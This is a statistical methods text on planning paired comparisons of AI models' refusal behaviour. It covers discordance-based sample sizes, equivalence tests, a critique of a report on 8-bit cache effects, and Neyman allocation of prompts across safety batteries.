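Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed more when the models' failures overlap more. With separate prompts for each model, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 prompts per model. If both models answer the same prompts and the better one fails only where the worse one also fails, ψ and δ are both 0.5%, and about 1,560 prompts are enough. If the two models fail independently, ψ is 1.49% and the test again needs about 4,700. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative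 diagnostic accuracy study*, which applies the same reasoning to medical tests, gives these two cases as the limits of ψ.

The next table shows the minimum detectable effect, in percentage points. "Impossible" marks results larger than ψ itself.

| Discordance rate ψ | 200 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 4% | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 2.0 (impossible) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
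| 0.5% | 1.4 (impossible) | 0.6 (impossible) | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 (impossible) | 0.3 (impossible) | 0.13 (impossible) |

The smallest detectable difference shrinks down each column as the models agree more often. With 1,000 prompts, it falls from 2.8 points to 0.3. But the difference between two models' refusal rates can never exceed their discordance rate, so models that disagree on 0.1% of prompts can differ by at most 0.1 points. The test can't reliably detect a difference that small.

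A difference is detectable with 80% power only if 2.80√(ψ/n) is at most ψ, which means nψ must be at least 7.85. The evaluator therefore needs enough prompts to produce at least eight discordant pairs on average. The exact calculation gave nearly the same answer, since 1,600 prompts at a discordance rate of 0.5% produce an average of eight.

Eight discordant pairs are enough only if the same model refuses in all of them. If the pairs split three to one, the test needs about 31, and if they split three to two, it needs about 196.

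| Split of disagreements | Prompts needed if ψ = 10% | Prompts needed if ψ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| All one way | 71 | 1,560 |
| 3 to 1 | 306 | 6,300 |
| 3 to 2 | 1,950 | 39,200 |

Textbooks can therefore appear to disagree about whether a low discordance rate helps. It reduces the number of prompts needed to detect a fixed difference in percentage points, because there is less noise, but increases the number needed when the split of disagreements between the models is fixed. The sample-size table in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* shows this increase for psychology experiments. A saturated battery is usually closer to the fixed-split case, because the difference between the models can't exceed the low discordance rate.

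The formula also assumes that the estimated difference is roughly normally distributed, which is untrue when discordant pairs are few. With three observed, 2.80√(ψ/n) is equivalent to a difference of about five prompts, yet the exact test needs at least six. With none, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of zero, which would mean the test could detect any difference, and the asymptotic test statistic is undefined because it divides by zero. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to binomial probabilities below 20 discordant pairs. An evaluator can use the same cut-off in planning and, below it, calculate how likely the test is to produce one of the significant splits in the earlier table.

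### The resolution ratio

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) uses the sample-size formula to check published rankings. Kotawala first calculates N*, the number of prompts needed for 80% power if the true gap between two models equaled the observed gap. The resolution ratio q is the number of prompts in the benchmark divided by N*, and Kotawala counts a gap as resolved if q is at least 1.

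For a single pair of models, q is a p-value on a different scale. A gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors from zero to be resolved but only 1.96 to be significant, so a gap that just reaches p = 0.05 has a q of about one half. One of Kotawala's examples compares Gemma-7B with Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 10,042 questions. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249, a gap of 0.46 percentage points. The asymptotic p-value is 0.049 and the exact one is 0.054. Resolving a gap of that size would take about 20,000 questions.

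Kotawala compared five models on four tasks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, four of the nine gaps between adjacently ranked models were unresolved. Adjusting for related questions raised that to six.

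These benchmarks measure accuracy, and most scores are far from 100%. Some neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro still agree as often as two models do on a saturated refusal test.

| Neighbouring ranks | Gap (points) | Discordance rate | Split of disagreements | N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 3.0% | 284–76 | 778 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.43% | 32–20 | 34,092 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 24% | 1,449–1,439 | 2.7 million |

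The last two gaps are nearly equal, but the models ranked third and fourth rarely disagree, so resolving the gap between them would take about one eightieth as many questions as resolving the other. That is still almost three times as many questions as the benchmark contains.

Kotawala checked the formula on three pairs of models by drawing repeated random samples of N* questions and running McNemar's test on each. The test was significant in 80% to 83% of samples, close to the intended 80%. But the true gaps were between 6 and 10 points, so the check provides little evidence about how well the formula works for tests with only a handful of disagreements.

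The ratio is also unstable when the observed gap is close to zero. On one task, two models split their disagreements 121–120, which gives an N* of 2.4 million. A few different answers would have changed that figure greatly. With no disagreements, the formula divides zero by zero. On a saturated battery, the evaluator should calculate N* from the smallest difference that would matter, chosen in advance, instead of from the observed gap.

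Kotawala also notes that someone who has only a sample-size calculator for unpaired samples may easily make the mistake of multiplying its answer by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompts. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the correct number of pairs is 1,028. Kotawala reports that the formula in Cohen's 1988 textbook and two common programs, G*Power and the R package pwr, give 736, which the adjustment reduces to 515, about half the correct number.

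This is because 736 accounts for the sampling variance of only one model. A comparison of two independent groups needs about 1,470 per group, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives the right answer. pwr's function for two proportions ordinarily uses the two-group formula. Programs and settings vary, though, so it is worth testing any calculator on this example before relying on it. The formula based on ψ avoids the problem because it needs no correlation.

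### Showing that a change did no harm

A nonsignificant result is not enough to support a no-harm claim, since even a 4–0 split is nonsignificant in the exact test. In an equivalence test, the evaluator starts from the hypothesis that the true difference is at least M, the largest difference they would tolerate, and claims equivalence only if the data reject that hypothesis.

The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the evaluator can reject a difference of +M or more, and the other whether they can reject a difference of −M or less. Running both tests at the 5% level amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −M and +M. Some researchers use the 95% interval, which is stricter. To claim that a change did no harm, known as non-inferiority, the evaluator needs only the test against a loss of M or more.

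*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) compares ways of choosing which eight frames of a long video to show a model before asking it a question. On 900 questions, Lin's own method scored 1.2 points higher than evenly spaced frames, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +4.1. This interval shows equivalence within 5 points but does not rule out a gain of 3 or 4. On subsets of 200 questions, a common size in that field, the minimum detectable effect was between 8.3 and 10.4 points, and 35.8% of random subsets reversed the sign of the difference.

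Showing that two models are equivalent takes fewer prompts when they agree more often. If their true refusal rates are the same, a no-harm test with 80% power needs about 6.2ψ/M² prompts, where ψ is the fraction of prompts on which they disagree and M is the margin. For a margin of 1 percentage point, that is about 2,500 prompts if they disagree on 4% of them, and 620 if they disagree on 1%.

The saving has a limit because the evaluator needs enough prompts that a loss of M would very probably produce at least one disagreement. By the rule of three, this takes about 3/M prompts, even if the models never disagree. For a margin of 3 points, the exact minimum is 99 prompts.

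### Technical Report 149

*Standardized Safety Battery* (Kadadekar, 2026), an independent researcher's Technical Report 149, applied these methods to refusals. It tested whether a memory-saving setting makes models less safe. While writing, a model stores intermediate results for the text so far in a key–value cache, and storing those numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they use. Three small models, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, answered every prompt once with the 16-bit cache and once with the 8-bit cache.

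The prompts came from four public batteries. HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests, while XSTest mixes 250 harmless prompts with 200 harmful ones. Each combination of model and battery is a separate comparison, for a total of 12. The counts below are totals across the three models.

| Battery | Paired prompts | Worse with 8 bits | Better with 8 bits | Stated minimum detectable effect (points) |
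|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 1,127 | 5 | 7 | 14.2–14.8 |
| JailbreakBench | 300 | 0 | 0 | 28.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 937 | 0 | 0 | 15.8–15.9 |
| XSTest | 1,173 | 7 | 8 | 14.0–14.3 |

All three models refused every JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT prompt under both settings. They also refused every harmful XSTest prompt and every request in HarmBench's standard category. These prompts account for 2,434 of the 3,537 pairs, more than two thirds, and produced no disagreements. Eleven of HarmBench's 12 discordant pairs came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and all 15 of XSTest's came from harmless prompts.

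Kadadekar found no significant difference in any of the 12 comparisons, which was almost certain given how few disagreements there were. Seven comparisons had no disagreements and four had four each, too few for the exact test to reach significance at the 5% level however they split. Only one model on XSTest had more, with 11 disagreements that split 7–4 (p = 0.55). Pooling all 27 disagreements gives a 12–15 split (p = 0.70).

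Kadadekar's first analysis of the pooled data produced an odds ratio above 3,400 because it used a formula for independent groups, which divides the product of the two concordant counts by the product of the two discordant counts. When nearly every pair agrees, this formula gives a huge number even if the settings are identical. The correct paired odds ratio is one discordant count divided by the other. With half a pair added to each count to avoid division by zero, it was 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 1.70. Kadadekar noticed that the original figure was impossible and documented the correction.

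#### The stated minimum detectable effects

The report gives minimum detectable effects of 14 to 28 points and warns that it could have missed smaller effects. All 12 figures equal 2.80/√n, which is the usual formula with the discordance rate, ψ, set to 1. This assumes that the two settings disagreed on every prompt, but the highest discordance rate in any comparison was 2.7%.

Substituting the observed rates does not fully solve the problem. For the five comparisons with any disagreements, the formula gives differences of 1.4 to 2.3 points. But four of these had a discordance rate of only about 1%, and the difference between two models cannot exceed their discordance rate. For the other seven comparisons, which had no disagreements, the formula gives zero.

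A direct calculation works better for the saturated batteries. If a model refuses every prompt at 16 bits, switching to 8 bits can only reduce refusals, so every disagreement goes the same way. The power of the exact test is then the chance of at least six disagreements. Power reaches 80% at a true drop of 7.8 points with JailbreakBench's 100 prompts, and at 2.5 points with StrongREJECT's 313. The study was therefore more sensitive on these batteries than its estimates of 28 and 16 points suggested, though still not sensitive to small changes.

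#### The equivalence claim

Kadadekar's main claim is that the two settings are equivalent within 3 points in all 12 comparisons, because every 95% bootstrap interval for the difference lies within that margin. However, as with a single refusal rate, resampling data with no disagreements only produces more data with no disagreements. In seven of the 12 comparisons, the interval runs from zero to exactly zero, and it would have done so whether the test used 10 prompts or 10,000.

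With no disagreements in 100 prompts, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the discordance rate is 2.95%. The difference in refusal rates can't exceed the discordance rate, so the three JailbreakBench comparisons pass an equivalence test at the 5% significance level, but they would have failed with 98 prompts. All three fail with the two-sided 95% interval that Kadadekar used, which has an upper bound of 3.6%. The StrongREJECT comparisons pass easily either way, with a two-sided bound of 1.2%.

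The bootstrap is also unreliable when there are only a few disagreements. One model had four disagreements on XSTest, all favouring the 8-bit setting. The bootstrap interval for the improvement runs from 0.26 to 2.07 points, which excludes zero, although the exact p-value is 0.125. The interval excludes zero because a resample has only about a 2% chance of missing all four prompts, and at least 2.5% of resamples would have to show no difference for the interval to reach zero.

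Kadadekar adds that 11 of the 12 comparisons would pass even with a margin of 1 point. But based on the report's own intervals, only the seven comparisons with zero-width intervals would pass.

In the XSTest comparison with 11 disagreements, the 8-bit setting was worse by 0.74 points over all 403 pairs, and the bootstrap interval from −0.74 to +2.48 is inside the 3-point margin. But 199 of those pairs were harmful prompts that the model always refused. On the 204 harmless prompts alone, the same 11 disagreements mean that over-refusal rose by 1.5 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −1.7 to +4.7, which is too wide to show equivalence within that margin.

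Including the 199 harmful prompts doesn't change the p-value from McNemar's test, but it does change the result of the equivalence test, because prompts on which both models give the same result shrink the estimated difference between the models and narrow its confidence interval. Anyone can therefore make a change look harmless by adding prompts on which the models are sure to agree. Researchers who claim that a change does no harm should specify the kind of prompt the claim covers and test only prompts of that kind.

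The margin matters as much as the interval. A margin of three percentage points may be tolerable for harmless requests that these models already refuse more than half the time, but for harmful requests that they always refuse, it would allow up to 30 new failures per thousand.

The missing answers are a more serious weakness. Kadadekar dropped a pair whenever the graders could not settle on a label for either answer. This removed 252 of the 3,789 pairs, over nine times as many as the 27 that disagreed. Nearly all were from HarmBench and XSTest, the two batteries with any disagreements. If even a tenth of the missing pairs disagreed, and most of those differed in the same direction, the pooled result could change. Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025) propose a method for no-harm tests on such incomplete data in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing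 values*. A simpler check is to recalculate the result with every missing pair counted against the new setting.

Kübler and colleagues' tests of an 8-bit cache on two larger Llama models also give some reason to expect a small effect, although they used questions about knowledge and reasoning instead of measuring refusals. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions (p = 0.00002), and the 70-billion-parameter model lost 0.29 points over about 20,000 (one-sided p = 0.025). Rerunning the smaller model with identical settings changed the score on 1.3% of questions, so the cache may not have caused some of Kadadekar's 27 disagreements either. A 0.3-point drop in the refusal rate would be well inside the 3-point margin, and ruling it out would take at least 1,000 prompts of the relevant kind even if the two settings never disagreed.

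## Dividing a fixed budget among batteries

Most safety evaluations compare two models on several batteries and pay for all of them from one budget. The best division depends on what the evaluator wants to learn, and reasonable goals can pull in opposite directions. Suppose an evaluator can afford to send 2,000 prompts to both models and has three batteries, with these illustrative discordance rates:

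| Battery | Discordance rate ψ | Discordant pairs per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 0.5% | 5 |
| Disguised harmful requests | 8% | 80 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 20% | 200 |

In practice these rates would be estimates from earlier models or a small pilot run. They also depend on which two models the evaluator compares, so a division that suits one pair may suit another badly.

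### Neyman allocation

One possible goal is to estimate the difference between the models' failure rates, averaged over the three batteries. Neyman allocation divides the budget to make this estimate as precise as possible. Jerzy Neyman published the rule in 1934 for surveys that sample separately from different groups of a population, and Alexander Tschuprow had published the same rule in 1923.

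Let each battery have a weight w in the average, a cost c per prompt and a sample of n prompts. The score on one prompt has a variance of about ψ. The weighted average then has variance

V = w₁²ψ₁/n₁ + w₂²ψ₂/n₂ + w₃²ψ₃/n₃

and the evaluator wants to make V as small as possible while spending exactly the budget C:

c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + c₃n₃ = C

A Lagrange multiplier, λ, combines the two conditions into one expression:

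L = V + λ(c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + c₃n₃ − C)

At the minimum, a small change in any one sample size leaves L unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to each n to zero gives

−w²ψ/n² + λc = 0, so n = w√ψ / √(λc)

Since λ is the same for every battery, n is proportional to w√(ψ/c), and the budget C determines the constant of proportionality. If S is the sum of w√(ψc) over the batteries, each battery gets C × w√(ψ/c) / S prompts. This allocation gives the smallest possible variance, S²/C.

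Kolenikov and Griva, in *Sampling with minimal strata size requirements*, derive the survey version in the same way and interpret the multipliers as prices. The multiplier λ equals w²ψ/(cn²), the reduction in variance from spending one more dollar on a battery. Neyman allocation makes this reduction the same in every battery, because if it were larger in one, the evaluator could estimate the average more precisely by moving money there.

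With equal weights and costs, each battery's share of the prompts is proportional to √ψ, which is 0.071, 0.283 and 0.447 for the three batteries. That gives 177 direct harmful requests, 706 disguised ones and 1,117 harmless ones. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.60 percentage points. An equal split gives 0.69 points and would need about 2,670 prompts to reach 0.60. The models disagree 40 times as often on the harmless battery as on the direct one, but the harmless battery gets only about six times as many prompts because the allocation depends on the square root of ψ.

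For paired tests, the survey formula should use the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' answers. Surveys usually use the standard deviation of single answers, √(p(1−p)), which can send prompts to the wrong battery. For example, suppose both models refuse half the prompts on a fourth battery but disagree on only 2%. Compared with a battery where both refuse 95% and disagree on 8%, the single-answer formula would give the fourth battery more than twice as many prompts, while the paired formula would give it half as many. No constant correction fixes this, because the benefit of pairing varies. Across 40 comparisons of models, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 1.33 to 5.39, with a median of 2.15.

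#### How much precision the exact division buys

Modest departures from the optimum increase the standard error only slightly. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* studies surveys that compromise between Neyman allocation and sampling in proportion to group size, and proves that the region around the best compromise is flat, so nearby allocations perform almost as well. Similarly, in the three-battery example, a division halfway between Neyman allocation and an equal split uses 422, 686 and 892 prompts. Its standard error is 0.63 points, compared with the minimum of 0.60, and it more than doubles the sample of direct harmful requests.

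In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared ways to allocate samples when testing a single model's accuracy. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by the model's reported confidence, then estimated its overall accuracy from 200 checked answers. Checking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Sampling in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points, and Neyman allocation based on the true variances reduced it to 2.41. Most of the improvement came from matching the sample to the group sizes, because the groups differed greatly in size.

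### Other goals and the divisions they favour

The evaluator may care more about the individual batteries than about their average. Each row of the next table gives the best division for a particular goal, except the equal split, which is a common default.

| Goal | Prompts in proportion to | Direct harmful | Disguised harmful | Harmless | Expected discordant pairs | Standard error of the average (points) |
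|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision in every battery | ψ | 35 | 561 | 1,404 | 0.2, 45, 281 | 0.69 |
| Most precise average | √ψ | 177 | 706 | 1,117 | 0.9, 56, 223 | 0.60 |
| Equal split | no dependence on ψ | 667 | 667 | 666 | 3.3, 53, 133 | 0.69 |
| Equal numbers of discordant pairs | 1/ψ | 1,839 | 115 | 46 | 9.2 in each | 2.4 |
| Most discordant pairs in total | all to the highest ψ | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0, 0, 400 | no estimate |

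The direct harmful battery gets anything from none of the budget to 92% of it.

Equal precision means that each battery's difference has the same standard error in percentage points. *Strategy to select most efficient RCT samples based on observational data* (2022) gives the rule for clinical trials as sampling each group in proportion to its variance. In the example, this gives every battery a standard error of 1.2 points. The direct battery needs only 35 prompts because its scores hardly vary, but a standard error of 1.2 points is too large to be useful when the two models can differ by at most 0.5 points.

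Giving every battery the same number of discordant pairs gives each about the same power, provided the disagreements split in the same proportion everywhere, say three to one. It also equalises relative precision, because when the discordance rate ψ is small, its standard error divided by ψ is about 1/√(nψ). Survey designers who set targets for relative precision likewise put more of their sample where relative variation is high. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* describes two such rules and contrasts them with Neyman allocation, which gives more of the sample to large groups with strong variation.

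In this example, equalising the number of discordant pairs across batteries makes every comparison weak. Nine discordant pairs reach significance in the exact McNemar test only if they split 9–0 or 8–1. To get nine pairs from the direct battery, the evaluator cuts the harmless battery to 46 prompts, where the smallest detectable difference is about 18 points. The average is also four times less precise than under Neyman allocation.

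The total number of discordant pairs across batteries is a poor way to judge a plan, because each pair is evidence only about the kind of prompt that produced it. Putting all 2,000 prompts into the harmless battery yields 400 pairs, the most possible, and lets the test detect a difference in over-refusal of about 2.8 points, but it gives no information about harmful requests.

A reader of a finished evaluation can invert the Neyman formula to find the weights that would make its division optimal. When costs are equal across batteries, these weights are proportional to n/√ψ. In the example, an equal split implies weights of 6.3, 1.6 and 1 for the direct, disguised and harmless batteries, while a split that yields equal numbers of discordant pairs implies weights of about 253, 4 and 1. The evaluator may have had another goal, but if the aim was a precise average, the evaluator needs to justify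 those weights.

### Whether an average across batteries means anything

Averaging refusal rates across harmful and harmless requests makes little sense, because a higher rate is good on one and bad on the other. Al Hasan and Biswas note that refusal frequency alone makes it hard to tell a well-calibrated model from one that achieves safety by refusing too much. A higher failure rate is bad on both kinds of request, but averaging failure rates can still hide a trade-off. If a new model's compliance rate on disguised harmful requests falls by 3 points and its refusal rate on harmless ones rises by 3 points, its average failure rate stays the same, so even a precise estimate of that average would miss the main change in the model's behaviour.

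If each battery's weight is the frequency of that kind of request multiplied by the harm of a failure, the weighted average measures the change in expected harm per request. Equal weights for the disguised and harmless batteries would be right if, for example, harmless requests were 100 times as common as disguised ones and a harmful answer were 100 times as bad as a needless refusal. The evaluator may know the frequencies from a product's logs, but the ratio of harms is a value judgement.

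Published averages often use equal weights without such a justification. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public leaderboard that averages five benchmarks. SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 plainly unsafe prompts, counts as much as AnthropicRedTeam, with 38,961 attacks. XSTest contributes one score for its harmless and harmful prompts together. A fifth of the average comes from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias that doesn't measure refusals.

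Kaiyom and colleagues already saw signs of saturation in 2024. A year later, the scores collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) showed how much the average had come to depend on one benchmark, HarmBench:

| Model | Average | HarmBench | Range of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96–1.00 |
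| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.93–0.99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.92–0.97 |

GPT-5's five scores add up to 0.34 more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and 0.33 of that difference comes from HarmBench. The other four benchmarks are nearly saturated, so averaging all five mostly shrinks the HarmBench gap to a fifth of its size. A reader who sees only the averages, 0.98 and 0.91, may think the models are similar on every kind of prompt.

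A single battery's score can also average several different abilities. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed 81 AI models' results on the four HELM benchmarks that contain harmful requests and found that three of the benchmarks were saturated. On HarmBench, they tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which prompts each AI model passed. They fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and predicted the rest. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text had a lower prediction error (log-loss) than the best single-ability model, 0.258 against 0.322.

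The abilities for direct and contextual requests were fairly closely correlated (0.79), but the ability for copyright requests correlated less with both (0.45 and 0.60). Stewart and colleagues argue that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised, so a low copyright score need not mean that the model is willing to help with dangerous requests. They recommend keeping the behaviours separate, but accept that a composite score may be good enough for ranking overall safety.

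An evaluator should therefore decide what counts as a battery before dividing the budget. A quarter of HarmBench's prompts concern copyright, and those prompts produced 11 of the 12 discordant pairs in Kadadekar's test of an 8-bit cache. An evaluator who used a single discordance rate for all of HarmBench would greatly overestimate how much they could learn about dangerous requests.

A plain average also assumes that every question is equally informative about the ability it measures, as Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*. They ask evaluators to state and justify such assumptions. For refusal tests, it is safest to base decisions on each battery's results and report any average alongside them, with its weights.

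### Severity and cost

Severity weights make more serious failures count more. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a test of whether models write secure code, weights medium-severity flaws at 1, high at 2 and critical at 4. It also reports an unweighted score and separate scores for each scenario and programming language, so readers who disagree with the weights can still use the results.

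If the evaluator in the example gives both harmful batteries a weight of 4 and the harmless one a weight of 1, Neyman allocation assigns 304 prompts to direct harmful requests, 1,216 to disguised ones and 480 to harmless ones. The direct battery still gets less than a sixth of the budget and would produce only one or two discordant pairs. It needs roughly 1,600 prompts to detect a difference when all disagreements go one way, and Neyman allocation would assign that many only if its weight were about 41 times that of each other battery. Plausible severity weights therefore still leave a saturated battery with too few prompts to detect a difference.

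Failures within a battery can also differ in severity. In OpenAI's 2025 paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, training models to give safe partial answers shifted unsafe answers towards less severe categories, a gain that a count of failures would partly miss. If the evaluator scores answers by severity, the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores replaces √ψ in the formula. Suppose a tenth of the discordant pairs involve a critical failure scored 4, the rest involve failures scored 1, and both models' failures are equally severe when they fail together. The average squared difference is then 2.5 times ψ, so the battery's standard deviation rises by 58%, and its sample grows by the same proportion relative to the others.

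Other things being equal, the optimal number of prompts in a battery is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per prompt. Suppose expert reviewers must grade the disguised requests, so that each costs four units while the other prompts cost one. With equal weights and a budget of 2,000 units, the optimal division is 131 direct requests, 261 disguised ones and 825 harmless ones, and the standard error of the average rises to 0.81 points. The ratio of disguised to harmless prompts is half what it would be if all prompts cost the same, but the disguised requests still take up more than half the budget.

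The cost of a prompt should include writing it, running it on both models and grading both answers. If reviewers' time is the main constraint, the evaluator can divide it separately. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) derives a version of Neyman allocation for essays that a machine has already scored. This version gives human graders more essays from the groups where the machine's errors vary most.

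### Why a saturated battery needs a minimum sample

Neyman allocation assumes the expected discordance rates are correct. If the models are expected to agree on nearly every direct harmful request, the formula assigns few samples to checking whether they do. But the evaluator is testing a new model because its behaviour might have changed, and a new failure on these requests would be among the most serious possible findings.

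Suppose the old model refuses every direct harmful request and the new one complies with 2% of them. With the 177 prompts that Neyman allocation provides, the exact test has only about a 15% chance of detecting the change, because detection requires at least six failures and the new model would produce three or four on average. With 628 prompts, the chance is about 99%.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a related problem in testing whether an update made a model more accurate. A judge model predicts which version answered each question correctly, and people then check selected questions one at a time until the evidence is conclusive. Neyman allocation rarely selects a question on which the judge is confident. To compensate, such a question is weighted heavily in the estimate when it is selected, so a single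 confident mistake by the judge could change the result drastically. Because the test has to allow for that possibility, evidence builds up slowly even if the judge makes no such mistakes.

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, Neyman allocation used more labels with a judge that was 99.9% accurate than with one that was 93.3% accurate. They instead set a floor on how often each question is selected, in proportion to how far its result could fall below the judge's prediction. The floor is designed for tests that can stop at any time, so it doesn't give a minimum for a fixed division. Their work does show that the division with the smallest variance can be a poor one for reaching a decision.

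Survey statisticians set minimum sample sizes for similar reasons. Molefe and Clark, in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, discuss an optimal rule that can leave some groups with no sample. Molefe (2022) reviews this literature and reports that simpler designs that sample every group are nearly as accurate.

A modest minimum sample per battery adds little variance to the overall estimate. Kolenikov and Griva planned a survey of 1,000 people in nine northeastern US states to estimate the share who are Hispanic. Under Neyman allocation, they would have interviewed five people in Vermont. A minimum of 20 per state raised the variance of the overall estimate by 2%, a minimum of 50 raised it by 15%, and a minimum of 100 raised it by 69%. The minimum of 100 left only a tenth of the interviews to allocate freely.

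### A procedure for dividing the budget

The evaluator should first write down a claim for each battery, because the claim determines the minimum sample size. The claims can be of different kinds.

For direct harmful requests, a useful claim is that the new model fails on fewer than 1%. By the rule of three, about 300 prompts are enough to support this claim if the model fails on none of them. A plan that allows up to two failures needs 628 prompts. If each model fails on 0.25% of the prompts and they never fail on the same one, ψ is 0.5%, as in the example, and this plan has a 79% chance of supporting the claim. The same result would show that the new model is less than 1 percentage point worse than the old one, since its failure rate can't have risen by more than its current value.

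On disguised requests, the evaluator might want 80% power to detect a 4-point difference between the models. The paired formula gives 385 prompts. On harmless requests, the evaluator might want to show that over-refusal has not risen by 5 points or more. If the true rates are equal, the no-harm formula, 6.2ψ/M², gives 496 prompts.

| Battery | Claim | Minimum prompts | Final division |
|---|---|---|---|
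| Direct harmful | New model fails on fewer than 1% | 628 | 628 |
| Disguised harmful | The models differ, if the true gap is 4 points | 385 | 532 |
| Harmless | Over-refusal rose by less than 5 points | 496 | 840 |
| Total | | 1,509 | 2,000 |

The evaluator next checks that the budget covers the minimums, which here total 1,509 and leave 491 prompts, and then has to choose a goal for the remainder. If the goal is a precise average, Kolenikov and Griva's method gives each battery the larger of its minimum and its Neyman share, adjusting λ until the allocations add up to the budget.

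With a few batteries, the evaluator can easily do this by hand. They start with the ordinary Neyman allocation, raise any battery below its minimum to that minimum, and divide the remaining prompts among the others. In this example, the Neyman allocation gives the direct battery 177 prompts, so the evaluator raises it to its minimum of 628. Dividing the remaining 1,372 prompts in proportion to √ψ gives the other two batteries 532 and 840, both above their minimums. If either had fallen short, the evaluator would have raised it to its minimum too and repeated the division.

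The minimums raise the standard error of the average from 0.60 to 0.66 points, which is equivalent to discarding about a fifth of the prompts. In return, each battery has enough prompts for its own claim. An evaluator who doesn't need the average could give the spare 491 prompts to whichever claim is most important or least certain.

Batteries also have maximum sizes. XSTest contains only 250 harmless prompts, so an evaluator relying on it could not run 840. Capping that battery at 250 and moving the spare prompts to disguised requests would raise the standard error of the average to 0.99 points, a larger increase than the minimums cause. It would also leave too few harmless prompts to support the no-harm claim. Writing new harmless prompts would be a better use of money than running more disguised requests.

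The minimums can exceed the budget. If the evaluator wanted to detect a 3-point difference on disguised requests and rule out a 4-point rise in over-refusal, the minimums would be 628, 690 and 775, a total of 2,093. Reducing every battery by 5% would leave all three claims short of their planned power. The evaluator should raise the budget, accept a larger detectable difference or give up one claim. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012) sets limits on the relative error of each group's estimate and of the overall estimate, then finds the smallest total sample that meets them all, rather than starting from a fixed budget.

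Sometimes the evaluator doesn't know exactly how many prompts the budget will cover, for instance because the price depends on the length of the answers. Kadane's *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata* shows how to order samples so that, whenever the money runs out, the variance is the smallest possible for the amount spent. A simple way to do this is to run each battery's minimum number of prompts first, then send each further prompt to the battery where it reduces the variance most per unit of cost. Going from n to n + 1 prompts in a battery reduces the variance by w²ψ/(n(n+1)). The order therefore depends only on the planned rates, weights and costs, so the evaluator can write it all out beforehand and early results cannot influence it.

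### When the budget cannot support a useful comparison

To check whether a battery can support a comparison at all, the evaluator multiplies its discordance rate by the number of prompts the whole budget would allow. If the product is below eight, no division of the budget gives the comparison 80% power. With 2,000 prompts, this rules out any battery with a discordance rate below about 0.4%.

The direct harmful battery in the example narrowly passes. Giving it every prompt would produce ten discordant pairs on average, but if those pairs split three to one, the chance of a significant result would be only about 24%. Even if all the discordant pairs go one way, the battery needs about 1,600 prompts, which leaves 400 for the other two batteries. The smallest differences those two could reliably detect would rise to about 6 and 8 points.

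For a battery like this, the evaluator should usually stop trying to show that one model is better and instead use the budget to bound the new model's failure rate. That bound may be what the people deciding on a release need most. If the budget is too small even for the bound, the evaluator can still run a small sample to catch a large regression, report the number of failures and prompts with a confidence interval, and state in the plan that the sample is too small to compare the models.

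An evaluator can reasonably combine several saturated batteries if they contain the same kind of request and the decision to combine them is made before seeing the results. Four batteries of direct harmful requests, with 500 prompts each and a discordance rate of 0.5%, would produce about ten discordant pairs together but only two or three each. The claim then applies to the combined set rather than to each battery. Adding harmless prompts to reach the required number of discordant pairs would not provide any more evidence about harmful requests.

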